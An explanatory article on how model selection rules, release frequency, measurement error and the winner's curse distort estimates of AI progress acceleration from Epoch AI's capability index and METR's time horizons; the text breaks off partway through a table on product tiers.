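# How the choice of models and the frequency of releases affect estimates of AI acceleration

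## What an acceleration estimate is made of

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence by comparing the scores of newer and older models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Progress is steady if scores rise by about the same amount every year, and has accelerated if the yearly rise grows. The best-known estimates of acceleration use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, and METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. People look for acceleration partly because AI systems might take over AI research and so speed up their own development. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect such a speed-up in benchmark scores.

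An acceleration estimate starts with a table that lists each model's score and release date. The analyst applies a rule for which models to include, then fits a line to the remaining points. The line may change slope at a date called the breakpoint. The speed-up ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

One analysis by Epoch AI has all the parts of an acceleration estimate. Its staff took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had scored higher than every earlier model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 candidate dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it, a speed-up ratio of 1.85.

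In symbols, with t for the date and τ for the breakpoint, the fitted line is

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint, so the slope is b before it and b + c after it, and the speed-up ratio is (b + c)/b. Because the early slope is the denominator, the ratio is sensitive to it. With a later slope of 15 points a year, an early slope of 10 gives a speed-up of 1.5, while an early slope of 6 gives 2.5. The early slope is often the less certain of the two, since the oldest models have the fewest benchmark scores.

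### Dates, scores and rows

Compiling the table of scores and release dates also takes judgement. In the data behind the 1.85 figure, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and the date 24 May 2024. A table that Epoch AI built from September 2026 data lists two versions of the model, one from May 2024 at 127.2 and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The record as of late May 2024 is therefore 132.3 in the earlier table but 128.8, set by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in the later one. That gap equals three to five months of progress at the slopes above, and it occurs seven weeks after the estimated breakpoint.

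An analyst must also choose which data points to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries four rules. "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release) keeps only models that beat every earlier one when they came out. "Named releases" keeps the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants. "Daily max" uses one data point per day, the best score so far (a running maximum). "Daily interpolated" connects successive records with straight lines instead of steps. An analyst can also keep every released model and fit a pooled trend. Each rule has its own distortions. For example, a running maximum favours models that scored well by luck.

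Whether a model counts as a record also depends on the group it is compared with. Epoch marks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 with a score of 137.6, as a record, although OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier. This is because Epoch ranks GPT-4.5 only against non-reasoning models, and o1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers.

### How Epoch AI scores a model

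A single benchmark is a poor measure of a trend over several years. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark, later models score near 100% on an easy one, and scores near either limit don't distinguish better models from worse ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from school testing. If some pupils take both an easy exam and a hard one, their marks show how much the exams differ in difficulty, and an examiner can then compare pupils who took only the easy exam with those who took only the hard one.

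The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, from the scores alone. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Take the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the coding benchmark WeirdML, which have the same difficulty of 145.4. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08.

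The scale for abilities and difficulties is arbitrary. As Ho and colleagues point out, the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by the same constant. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force abilities to follow a straight line over time.

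Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, new results can change an old model's ECI score even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the institute also changed its fitting method on 4 November 2026, switching to a Bayesian model that gives each ability a range of plausible values. Anyone comparing two ECI slopes should check that both come from the same edition of the index.

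### How METR reads off a time horizon

METR starts from people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. The 170 tasks ran from about a second to around 30 hours. Thirteen AI models then tried each task about eight times, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve of success against task length:

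chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task and β is the steepness of the curve. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so its 20% point is just under four hours.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had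 mixed results on the rest.

The two formulas are nearly the same. METR's has the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's has ability, and the logarithm of the task's length where Epoch's has difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes people, while Epoch infers it from models' scores.

METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, put the usual error in an individual model's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. Slopes are more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon at once, and Kwa and colleagues trust their trend more than any single point on it. Slopes become less reliable when an error falls mainly on the newest models. A correction that METR (2026) described in March cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, which flattens the recent part of the trend line. METR also warned that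 its task set could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What a straight line means on each scale

Analysts plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale because the horizons grow by multiplication. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested have horizons ranging from seconds to an hour, and on a linear scale the early models would all appear close to zero.

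The choice of axis can create or remove an acceleration. Suppose time horizons measured every six months are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. On an ordinary axis, the first year adds 3 hours and the second adds 12, a fourfold speed-up. On a logarithmic axis, each year adds two doublings, so the speed-up ratio is exactly 1. "Linear progress" on the logarithmic axis therefore means a constant doubling time, and acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened. The slope is one divided by the doubling time, so Ho and colleagues convert a drop from seven months to four into a speed-up of 7/4, or 1.75. METR justifies the logarithmic axis empirically. For models from early 2019 to March 2025, steady doubling every 212 days fitted the data much better than a straight line on the ordinary axis or a hyperbola.

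Nobody takes the logarithm of an ECI score, because the formula already has one inside it. Rearranged, it gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

where p is the expected score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. Ten points multiply them by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML. A straight line in ECI is a steady multiplication of this kind. Epoch AI says that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the equal spacing comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A different curve would space the same models differently and could bend a straight trend.

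METR's time horizons give some outside support for the spacing. Ho and colleagues found a close linear relation between their ability scores and the logarithm of those horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months. But both scales rely heavily on coding and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

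### Four questions that sound alike

"How fast is AI improving?" can mean at least four things, and an estimate that answers one may be badly wrong about another.

Someone who wants to know what the public can use next year needs the trend of the best public model, so the natural data points are the releases that set a new record. Someone studying a single company needs the releases that beat that company's previous best, including those that never led the industry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies a single company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its headline result as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

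Companies use models internally before releasing them, so the best internal model can improve at a different rate from the best public one. The time between internal use and release is the release lag. If the lag were always four months at every company, the internal trend would have the same slope as the public one and run four months ahead. While the lag is shrinking, public models improve faster than internal ones, and an analyst who sees only releases will mistake this catching-up for faster research.

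Last, an estimate can be based on the typical released model. Companies release smaller, cheaper models alongside their best ones, so a new model isn't always an improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 161.7, on 23 April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant, with an ECI of 143.6, twelve days later. OpenAI chose to sell a weaker model, so the 18-point drop doesn't show a decline in what it could build.

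### Six invented models

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, release three models each.

| Model | Release date | Score | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | January 2024 | 120 | 120 |
| Birch 1 | July 2024 | 100 | 120 |
| Birch 2 | January 2025 | 112 | 120 |
| Alder 2 | July 2025 | 135 | 135 |
| Birch 3 | January 2026 | 140 | 140 |
| Alder 3 | July 2026 | 137 | 140 |

The running maximum stays at 120 for a year and a half, rises to 135 and then to 140, and stays there. The three models that set records, Alder 1, Alder 2 and Birch 3, lie on a straight line with a slope of 10 points a year.

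The pooled trend uses all six rows. Its least-squares slope is the sum of (t − mean t)(s − mean s) divided by the sum of (t − mean t)², where t is the date in years after the start and s is the score. The mean of t is 1.25 and the mean of s is 124. The two sums are 57 and 4.375, so the slope is 13.0 points a year.

The pooled trend is therefore 30% steeper than the record trend, though both come from the same table. Birch's weak early models pull down the left end of the pooled line, and by 2026 there are no weak releases to pull down the right end. This result also depends on Birch 1. Removing it lowers the pooled slope to 9.6, below the record slope, which stays the same because Birch 1 never set a record.

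Neither company's rate of improvement matches either figure. Alder's models improve by about 7 points a year and Birch's by about 27, because Birch starts 20 points behind and ends up ahead. The table doesn't show how quickly the best model inside either company improves, because it has no column for the date when each model first existed.

The pooled slope cannot stay above the record slope forever, because if both lines continued, they would cross in early 2028, and the typical model would then be better than the best one.

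## Tracking the best model so far

Most published trends follow the best model rather than the typical one. The running maximum at date t is the highest score among the models released by then:

M(t) = max { sᵢ : dᵢ ≤ t }

Here sᵢ is the score of model i and dᵢ is its release date. When a company releases a new model, M jumps to that model's score if it is higher than the current M, and otherwise stays the same.

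### Three ways to plot it

An analyst can turn M(t) into data points by keeping only the record releases, by carrying each record forward day by day, or by interpolating between records. Epoch AI says that keeping only record releases was the default in its earlier analyses and in METR's.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 on 7 October 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. An analyst who keeps only releases that set a record has no data point for 28 October, halfway between the two. One who carries the record forward uses 150.3 for that date, and one who interpolates uses 151.7.

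These choices change how much each model counts. In the table that Epoch AI built from September 2026 data, GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023. It is one of the ten points in Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. If Epoch had carried records forward day by day, GPT-4 would have supplied 352 of 717 points, nearly half. Those 352 points would all repeat one measurement, so ordinary regression software would report error bars that are far too narrow. Epoch allows for this by dropping whole blocks covering 10% of the days when it tests how stable its daily results are. For release data, it drops one model at a time.

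With interpolation, the value for 28 October depends on a model released three weeks later, so nobody could have calculated it that day. Epoch includes the interpolated form because, when records are few and the line moves in steps, more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models hides stalls. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. By mid-August, companies had released another 20 models in Epoch's table, and none beat it, though Claude Opus 5 came within a point. Epoch's fitted line stops at the June record, so those two months don't affect its slope. Extended to 1 September, the line reaches 165.2, 2.7 points above the best model then. That gap isn't alarming, because Epoch's 90% range for the next record on that date ran from about 162 to 171. But an analyst who counted the June record as the best score on every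 day until 1 September would have added 84 flat days and found a lower slope.

### What speaks for it

The running maximum shows what the best available model can do, which many people care about. If one model can find security flaws in widely used software, releasing ten weaker models doesn't take that ability away.

The 20 models that followed Claude Fable 5 scored 154.7 on average, almost eight points below the record, and the lowest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 145.2. A pooled trend counts each of them as evidence about the state of AI in summer 2026, while the running maximum leaves them out. The running maximum also hardly depends on how many small models the index covers, but fifty extra small models could change a pooled slope considerably.

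Tracking only the best model so far leaves most of the data unused. Epoch's line for reasoning models is fitted to 13 releases out of roughly 115, so an error in one of those 13 scores affects the line more than it would in a pooled fit.

### Lucky scores become records

Every score is a model's true ability plus some error. A score is more likely to set a new record when its error is positive. The running maximum keeps only the record scores, so it usually drops those with negative error.

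The running maximum also looks smoother than the scores of successive releases because it leaves out any drops. Epoch's table has GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023 and its June version at 121.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 144.6 in March 2025 to 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. Some of these drops may have been real and others measurement error.

Sports records keep improving even if athletes' performance stays constant, because more attempts give more chances of an exceptional result. *Evolution of athletic records* (Gembris, Taylor and Suter, 2007) derives formulas for this effect. For world records, it finds true improvement in only 20–50% of the disciplines examined.

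Suppose that 100 equally good models come out in random order and that each gets a slightly different score by luck. The first is a record automatically. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, and the third has a one in three chance of being the best of three. In general the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n, because any of the n is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records is therefore

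1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

For 100 models this comes to 5.2. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) points out that the result holds for any continuous distribution of scores, so the size of the errors doesn't matter.

A few records are weak evidence of progress, but Epoch's reasoning models set 13, where about 115 equally capable models would have set five by luck. The size of the rise is stronger evidence. The record rose by 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026, and luck among 115 equal models would account for less than five of them, so nearly all of the rise is real progress. Luck matters more when an analyst compares two slopes, because an error of one or two points can noticeably change a speed-up ratio.

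### How much luck adds

The size of the effect depends on the measurement error and the number of candidates, meaning models with a real chance of setting the record. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points if the errors are normally distributed. The table shows how far the highest score is expected to exceed the candidates' true ability when they are all equally able.

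| Equal candidates | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess, in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

Going from 2 candidates to 10 raises the best score by about 1.8 points even with no progress. At Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year, that equals six or seven weeks of progress.

If the number of candidates stays constant, most of this upward bias doesn't change the slope. For example, if ten models compete for the record every year, the best score is about 2.8 points too high in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the whole line moves up by about the same amount.

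When the number of candidates grows, the best score rises faster than true ability. If true ability rises by 14 points in a year while the field grows from 2 candidates to 10, the best score rises by 15.8 points, and an analyst would calculate a speed-up ratio of 1.13 even though progress had not sped up. The effect fades unless the number of candidates keeps multiplying, and even another fivefold increase, from 10 to 50, adds only 1.3 points.

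Real models don't compete in yearly batches, of course. Each new one has to beat every earlier one, and the later models are usually better. Franke and colleagues analyse a model of this situation that the statisticians Ballerini and Resnick introduced for sports records in an improving population. The score of the nth competitor is

Xₙ = Yₙ + c·n

where Yₙ is random luck and c is the steady gain from one competitor to the next. Without a gain, records become ever rarer, at the rate 1/n. With a steady gain, Ballerini and Resnick proved that the share of competitors who set a record settles at a constant level above zero, provided that the luck has a finite average.

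The share has a simple formula if luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. It is

p = 1 − e^(−c)

with c measured in units of the distribution's scale, about 0.78 standard deviations. Take a true gain of 14 points a year, one serious release a month, and an error of 1.8 points. Then c is 0.83 and p is 56%. Every new model is better than the one before, yet 44% of them fail to set a record and disappear from the data.

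By the same algebra, the running maximum lies above the newest model's true ability by an average of −ln p in scale units, which is 0.8 points in this example. Once the series has settled, this average gap is the same every month, so the measured slope is right even though the level is slightly high. If companies release twice as many models along the same true trend, the gap grows to 1.5 points. The measured slope is too steep while the gap is growing and correct again afterwards.

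### Where in the series the luck falls

The effect of a lucky score on the speed-up ratio depends on its date. A lucky score late in the data raises the ratio by making the recent slope steeper, and one at the very start raises it by making the early slope flatter. A lucky score near the breakpoint lowers the ratio, because it lifts the end of the early line or the beginning of the later one.

GPT-4 is a good test of how much one score can matter, because it is the only model at the start of Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. That line rises by 6.4 points a year and the one for reasoning models by 14.2, a ratio of 2.2. If GPT-4's true score were two points lower, which is well inside its 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, GPT-4 Turbo's 126.0 in January 2024 would also count as a record. Refitting the early line with both changes gives 7.5 points a year and lowers the ratio to 1.9. That is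 still an acceleration, but a modest error in one old score would account for a quarter of the ratio's excess over 1.

Some models set the record by less than a point. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77, and if the errors in their scores were independent, there would be roughly a two in five chance that GPT-5.5 Pro is the better model. Such small margins have little effect on the slope, because the two scores are nearly equal, but they are weak evidence of which model is better.

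### Errors that models share

The figures so far assume that each model's error is independent of the others. But the errors are correlated, because Epoch estimates every model's ability from a common pool of benchmarks. If the estimated difficulty of one benchmark is wrong, the ability estimates of all the models tested on it will tend to shift in the same direction. A shared shift doesn't change the models' ranking, so it doesn't put any of them in the lead by luck.

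If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, going from 2 candidates to 10 adds 0.9 points to the excess instead of 1.8. Models from the same company probably share more of their error than models from different companies, but Epoch's table gives only a separate interval for each model, which isn't enough to estimate how much.

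Errors shared across models can bias the slope even when no model sets a record by luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the scale, so they have no error by construction, and intervals tend to widen further from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while GPT-5.5 Pro's is 5.9 points wide. If the index overstated every model's distance above GPT-5 by 5%, the slope above 150 would be 5% too steep, and correcting for lucky records would not fix it.

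### Candidates that nobody sees

The number of candidates can exceed the number of releases, because companies test variants privately and publish only some of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models using visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

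The researchers then submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, publishing the best of 20 tested variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the bias at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and noted that the two identical copies had overlapping error ranges. LMArena also objected that an earlier simulation, with a claimed gain of 100 points, used an arbitrary amount of variation between variants.

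The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The error ranges of the identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 points each, so a typical gap between them would be 12 points and the observed 17 is unremarkable, as LMArena argues. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would gain it about 22. LMArena's smaller figure implies errors about half as large, as expected with more votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate.

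The note also separates real improvement from measurement error when a company picks the best of many variants. If the variants truly differ, testing them helps the company find a better model, and the higher score is deserved. Only the part of the gain that comes from measurement error is bias. This seems right, and it limits how much private testing can distort a capability trend. If a company picks its variant on one benchmark and an independent institute then tests the released model on another, the second score reflects the real improvement but little of the luck. An index that reuses the scores on which the company based its choice includes the luck as well.

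### Correcting for luck

Economists and statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) studies it with data from JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the others showed little effect. The government tried to copy San Jose's programme at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the usual estimate overstated the winning site's effect about 85% of the time.

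Yet when Andrews and colleagues corrected the actual San Jose figure for the winner's curse, it barely changed, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. The disappointing results elsewhere must have had other causes too. Similarly, for AI records, luck is less likely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point lead over the previous record than GPT-5 Pro's 0.29-point lead.

Before correcting a record score, an analyst has to decide whether it should measure the true ability of the model that set it or the best true ability among the available models. Suppose model A has a true ability of 150 and scores 152, while model B has a true ability of 151 and scores 150.5. The record of 152 overstates A's ability by two points but the best available ability by only one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that these two errors always differ by the ability lost by picking the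 wrong model, which is one point here. For a frontier trend, the error relative to the best available ability is the one that matters.

One remedy is to repeat the whole analysis, including the list of record-setting models, on many resampled versions of the data. Epoch AI refits the trend in 500 resampled versions of its index, each with slightly different scores. A model that barely holds the record in the published table may lose it in many of these versions, so the spread of the 500 slopes reflects uncertainty about which models set records. Resampling the scores but keeping the original list of records leaves out that uncertainty.

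Resampling measures uncertainty better than it removes bias, however. Each resampled version adds new noise to scores that already contain some, which tends to inflate the record further. The average rise in the record across versions gives an estimate of the bias, which can then be subtracted. If the candidates are truly equal, this removes only about 41% of the bias, because doubling the noise variance multiplies the expected excess by √2, or about 1.41. For ten equal candidates and an error of 1.8 points, 1.6 of the original 2.8 points of bias would remain.

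Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each noisy score towards the level one would expect for a model of that kind and date:

adjusted score = expected + w·(score − expected), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the measurement error and τ is the true spread of models around the expected level. If the two are equal, w is one half. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 when Epoch's trend line stood at 160.1, so its adjusted score would then be 160.9. The method's weakness is that it depends on the expected level chosen. Shrinking every score towards a single straight line will flatten a real acceleration as well as a false one. Andrews and colleagues also found that a common form of shrinkage, which assumes that true values follow a bell curve, reduced the bias in data on American neighbourhoods but didn't remove it. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending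 on the city.

Other corrections are designed specifically for winners. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents one that works however the candidates' errors depend on each other, which suits an index with shared benchmarks. Such methods can make estimates much less precise. In the neighbourhood data, the average interval grew from 1.1 percentile points to 3.6 with the correction that Andrews and colleagues recommend for general use, and to 21.5 with a stricter one.

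The cleanest remedy is to test the record holder again, because the new results don't include the luck that made it the winner. LMArena adopted a version of this in its reply. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel before a release, the published score stays "provisional" until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. With a fixed set of benchmarks, an analyst can instead pick the record holders using half of the benchmarks and score them on the other half. But picks based on half the data are worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting the data this way reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

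In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that the best of these methods depended on how far apart the options were. The uncorrected score had the least bias when one option was clearly ahead. When the options were equal, it was better to split the data, choose an option with one half and measure it with the other, then swap the halves. Between these extremes, subtracting a resampled estimate of the bias worked best for an analyst who wants the value of the truly best option.

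Retesting should include the models that scored just below the record holder. Retesting only the record holder corrects errors that raised its score, but leaves an equally good model with an unlucky first score below the best-so-far line. For mid-2026, that means retesting GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 along with Claude Fable 5, since all four scored within 1.5 points of each other.

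## Fitting a trend to every released model

A pooled regression keeps every model, whether or not it set a record, and fits one line through all the scores:

scoreᵢ = a + b·dᵢ + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the release date of model i and eᵢ is the distance of its score from the line. The slope b is the yearly change in the average score of released models. That average rises when companies learn to build better models, but also when they stop releasing weak ones or when the people who compile the scores stop testing weak ones.

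The main argument for pooling is that it uses all the data. In Epoch AI's table, the 41 models dated January to June 2026 average 150.6, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The record at the end of June is a single score with a standard error of about 2. If one model's score is two points too high, the average rises by 0.05 points, while the record can rise by two. Pooling also avoids the upward bias that arises because luck helps set records.

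The number of models in a dataset can exaggerate this advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) pooled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from one leaderboard, where 770 models derive from only 211 base models. Variants of one base model have much in common, so these 770 provide less information than 770 unrelated models would.

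### The average and the record disagree

The table below uses scores Epoch AI had published by 1 September 2026. For each year, it compares the average score of models dated January to June with the highest score among all models dated up to the end of that June.

| January–June | Models | Average ECI | Gain | Record at end of June | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 98.9 | – | 126.2 | – |
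| 2024 | 31 | 115.8 | 16.9 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 33 | 138.8 | 23.0 | 147.5 | 17.5 |
| 2026 | 41 | 150.6 | 11.8 | 162.5 | 15.0 |

Going by the average, progress halved in the last year. Going by the record, it slowed by about a seventh.

The gains in the average and the record differ by the change in the gap between them. That gap shrank from 27.3 points in 2023 to 14.2 in 2024 and 8.7 in 2025, then grew to 11.9 in 2026. The average therefore gained 13.1 points more than the record from 2023 to 2024 and 5.5 more from 2024 to 2025, but 3.1 less from 2025 to 2026.

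Part of the first year's narrowing came from other developers closing in on GPT-4 while it held the record. No later model has led for as long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

### Small models leave the table

Much of the rest comes from small models. Of the 23 models from early 2023, 13 have a stated size below 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as do 15 of the 31 from early 2024. No model from early 2025 or early 2026 has a stated size below 20 billion, although some closed models of undisclosed size may be that small.

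The small models of 2023 averaged 89.6, more than 36 points below GPT-4. One of them, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, scored 54.3, with a 90% interval from 33 to 72. Dropping it would raise the 2023 average by two points.

Without the small models, the four averages are 111.0, 123.6, 138.8 and 150.6, and the gains between them are 12.6, 15.2 and 11.8. So 7.8 of the 23.0 points gained between 2024 and 2025 came from small models dropping out of the table. That inflated gain is the main reason the next one looks so much smaller.

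The choice of models affects a fitted slope just as much. A line fitted to all 128 models, dated by year, rises 17.6 points a year. Without the 28 small models, it rises 13.3 points a year, close to the 12.6 for a line fitted to the four June records.

Developers kept making small models in 2025. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 2,400 additional open-weight (downloadable) models dated from April 2024 to March 2026. They could still estimate what a 13-billion-parameter model achieves at the end of that period.

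The change was in which models got an ECI score. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks. *Included benchmarks* lists 14 tests for which Epoch AI uses developers' own scores, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Developers of small models routinely published results on these tests in 2023, which is probably how so many of those models qualified.

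An earlier edition of the data, in which Epoch AI recorded how people can access each model, has the same pattern. Of the 14 models dated January to June 2023, 12 had open weights, compared with 7 of the 32 dated to the same months of 2025.

A trend fitted to "every released model" includes only the models that somebody scored. Epoch AI's current method also requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%. This rule can exclude a weak model that scores near zero on most tests, which would raise the early averages and flatten the pooled trend without affecting any record-high scores.

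### More Chinese models enter

The mix of models also changed over the last year, which affected that year's gain in the opposite direction. Chinese developers supplied 5 of the 33 models in early 2025 and 18 of the 41 in early 2026.

To separate the change in the mix from improvement within groups, let wₖ be group k's share of the models and mₖ its average score, with a prime marking the later year:

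change in average = Σ wₖ(m′ₖ − mₖ) + Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)m′ₖ

The first sum is the improvement with the shares held at their old levels, and the second is the effect of the change in shares. In early 2025 the Chinese models averaged 138.4 and the others 138.9. A year later the averages were 148.3 and 152.4. If the shares had stayed at their 2025 levels, the overall 2026 average would have been 151.8 instead of 150.6, so the change in mix reduced the gain by 1.2 points.

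With that correction, and without the small models, the average gained 15.2 points in one year and 13.0 in the next. The gain fell by a seventh, the same as for the record. The match is partly luck, and grouping the models differently would give a somewhat different number. The Chinese share makes almost no difference to the earlier gain, because the two groups were level in 2025.

The mix of models within each group also changes. The five Chinese models of early 2025 were mostly their developers' best, such as DeepSeek-R1, while the 18 of early 2026 include cheaper models such as Qwen 3.6 Flash, which scored 144.2. Some of the slower gain among Chinese models is therefore another effect of composition, but the formula counts it as slower improvement.

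### One product, several rows

How companies divide up a product line also affects the pool. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released its coding model Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, which scored from 87.3 to 119.2. Those six rows lower the average for July to December 2024 from 128.2 to 124.2. If Alibaba had released only the largest size, the average would have been higher, even though the company would have been no better at building models.

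OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna on 9 July 2026, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. The three average 158.7, 2.4 points below Sol alone. Terra and Luna give buyers cheaper options, but in a pooled trend they lower the estimate for the year in which they appear.

Equal weighting causes both problems. Cerebras-GPT-13B, at 82.3, counts as much as GPT-4, released six days earlier, though far more people used GPT-4.

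### Narrower pools

The next table gives the yearly gains in the same data for several designs that lie between the full pool and the running maximum. The last column shows the latest gain divided by the previous one, so a value below 1 means progress slowed.

| What the analyst tracks | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scored models | 16.9 | 23.0 | 11.8 | 0.51 |
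| Average without models under 20 billion parameters | 12.6 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| Average of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 0.81 |
| 90th percentile of all scored models | 12.8 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 0.66 |
| Running maximum | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 0.85 |

The three-company average describes how fast the leading companies' products improve. It leaves out the open models, whose numbers change most, and still includes 6 to 20 models per half-year. But it mixes expensive models with cheap ones, so it shifts when a company adds a budget version. Epoch AI's "named releases" rule deals with this by dropping minor variants, but someone has to judge which variants are minor.

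### Following one tier

An analyst can go further and follow a single product tier, which shows what a customer gains by always buying the same kind of model. Opus is the larger of the two Anthropic tiers below, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line.

| Tier | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Points a year, 2024–25 | Points a year, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 126.5 (February) | 143.0 (May) | 157.7 (May) | 13.5 | 14.5 |
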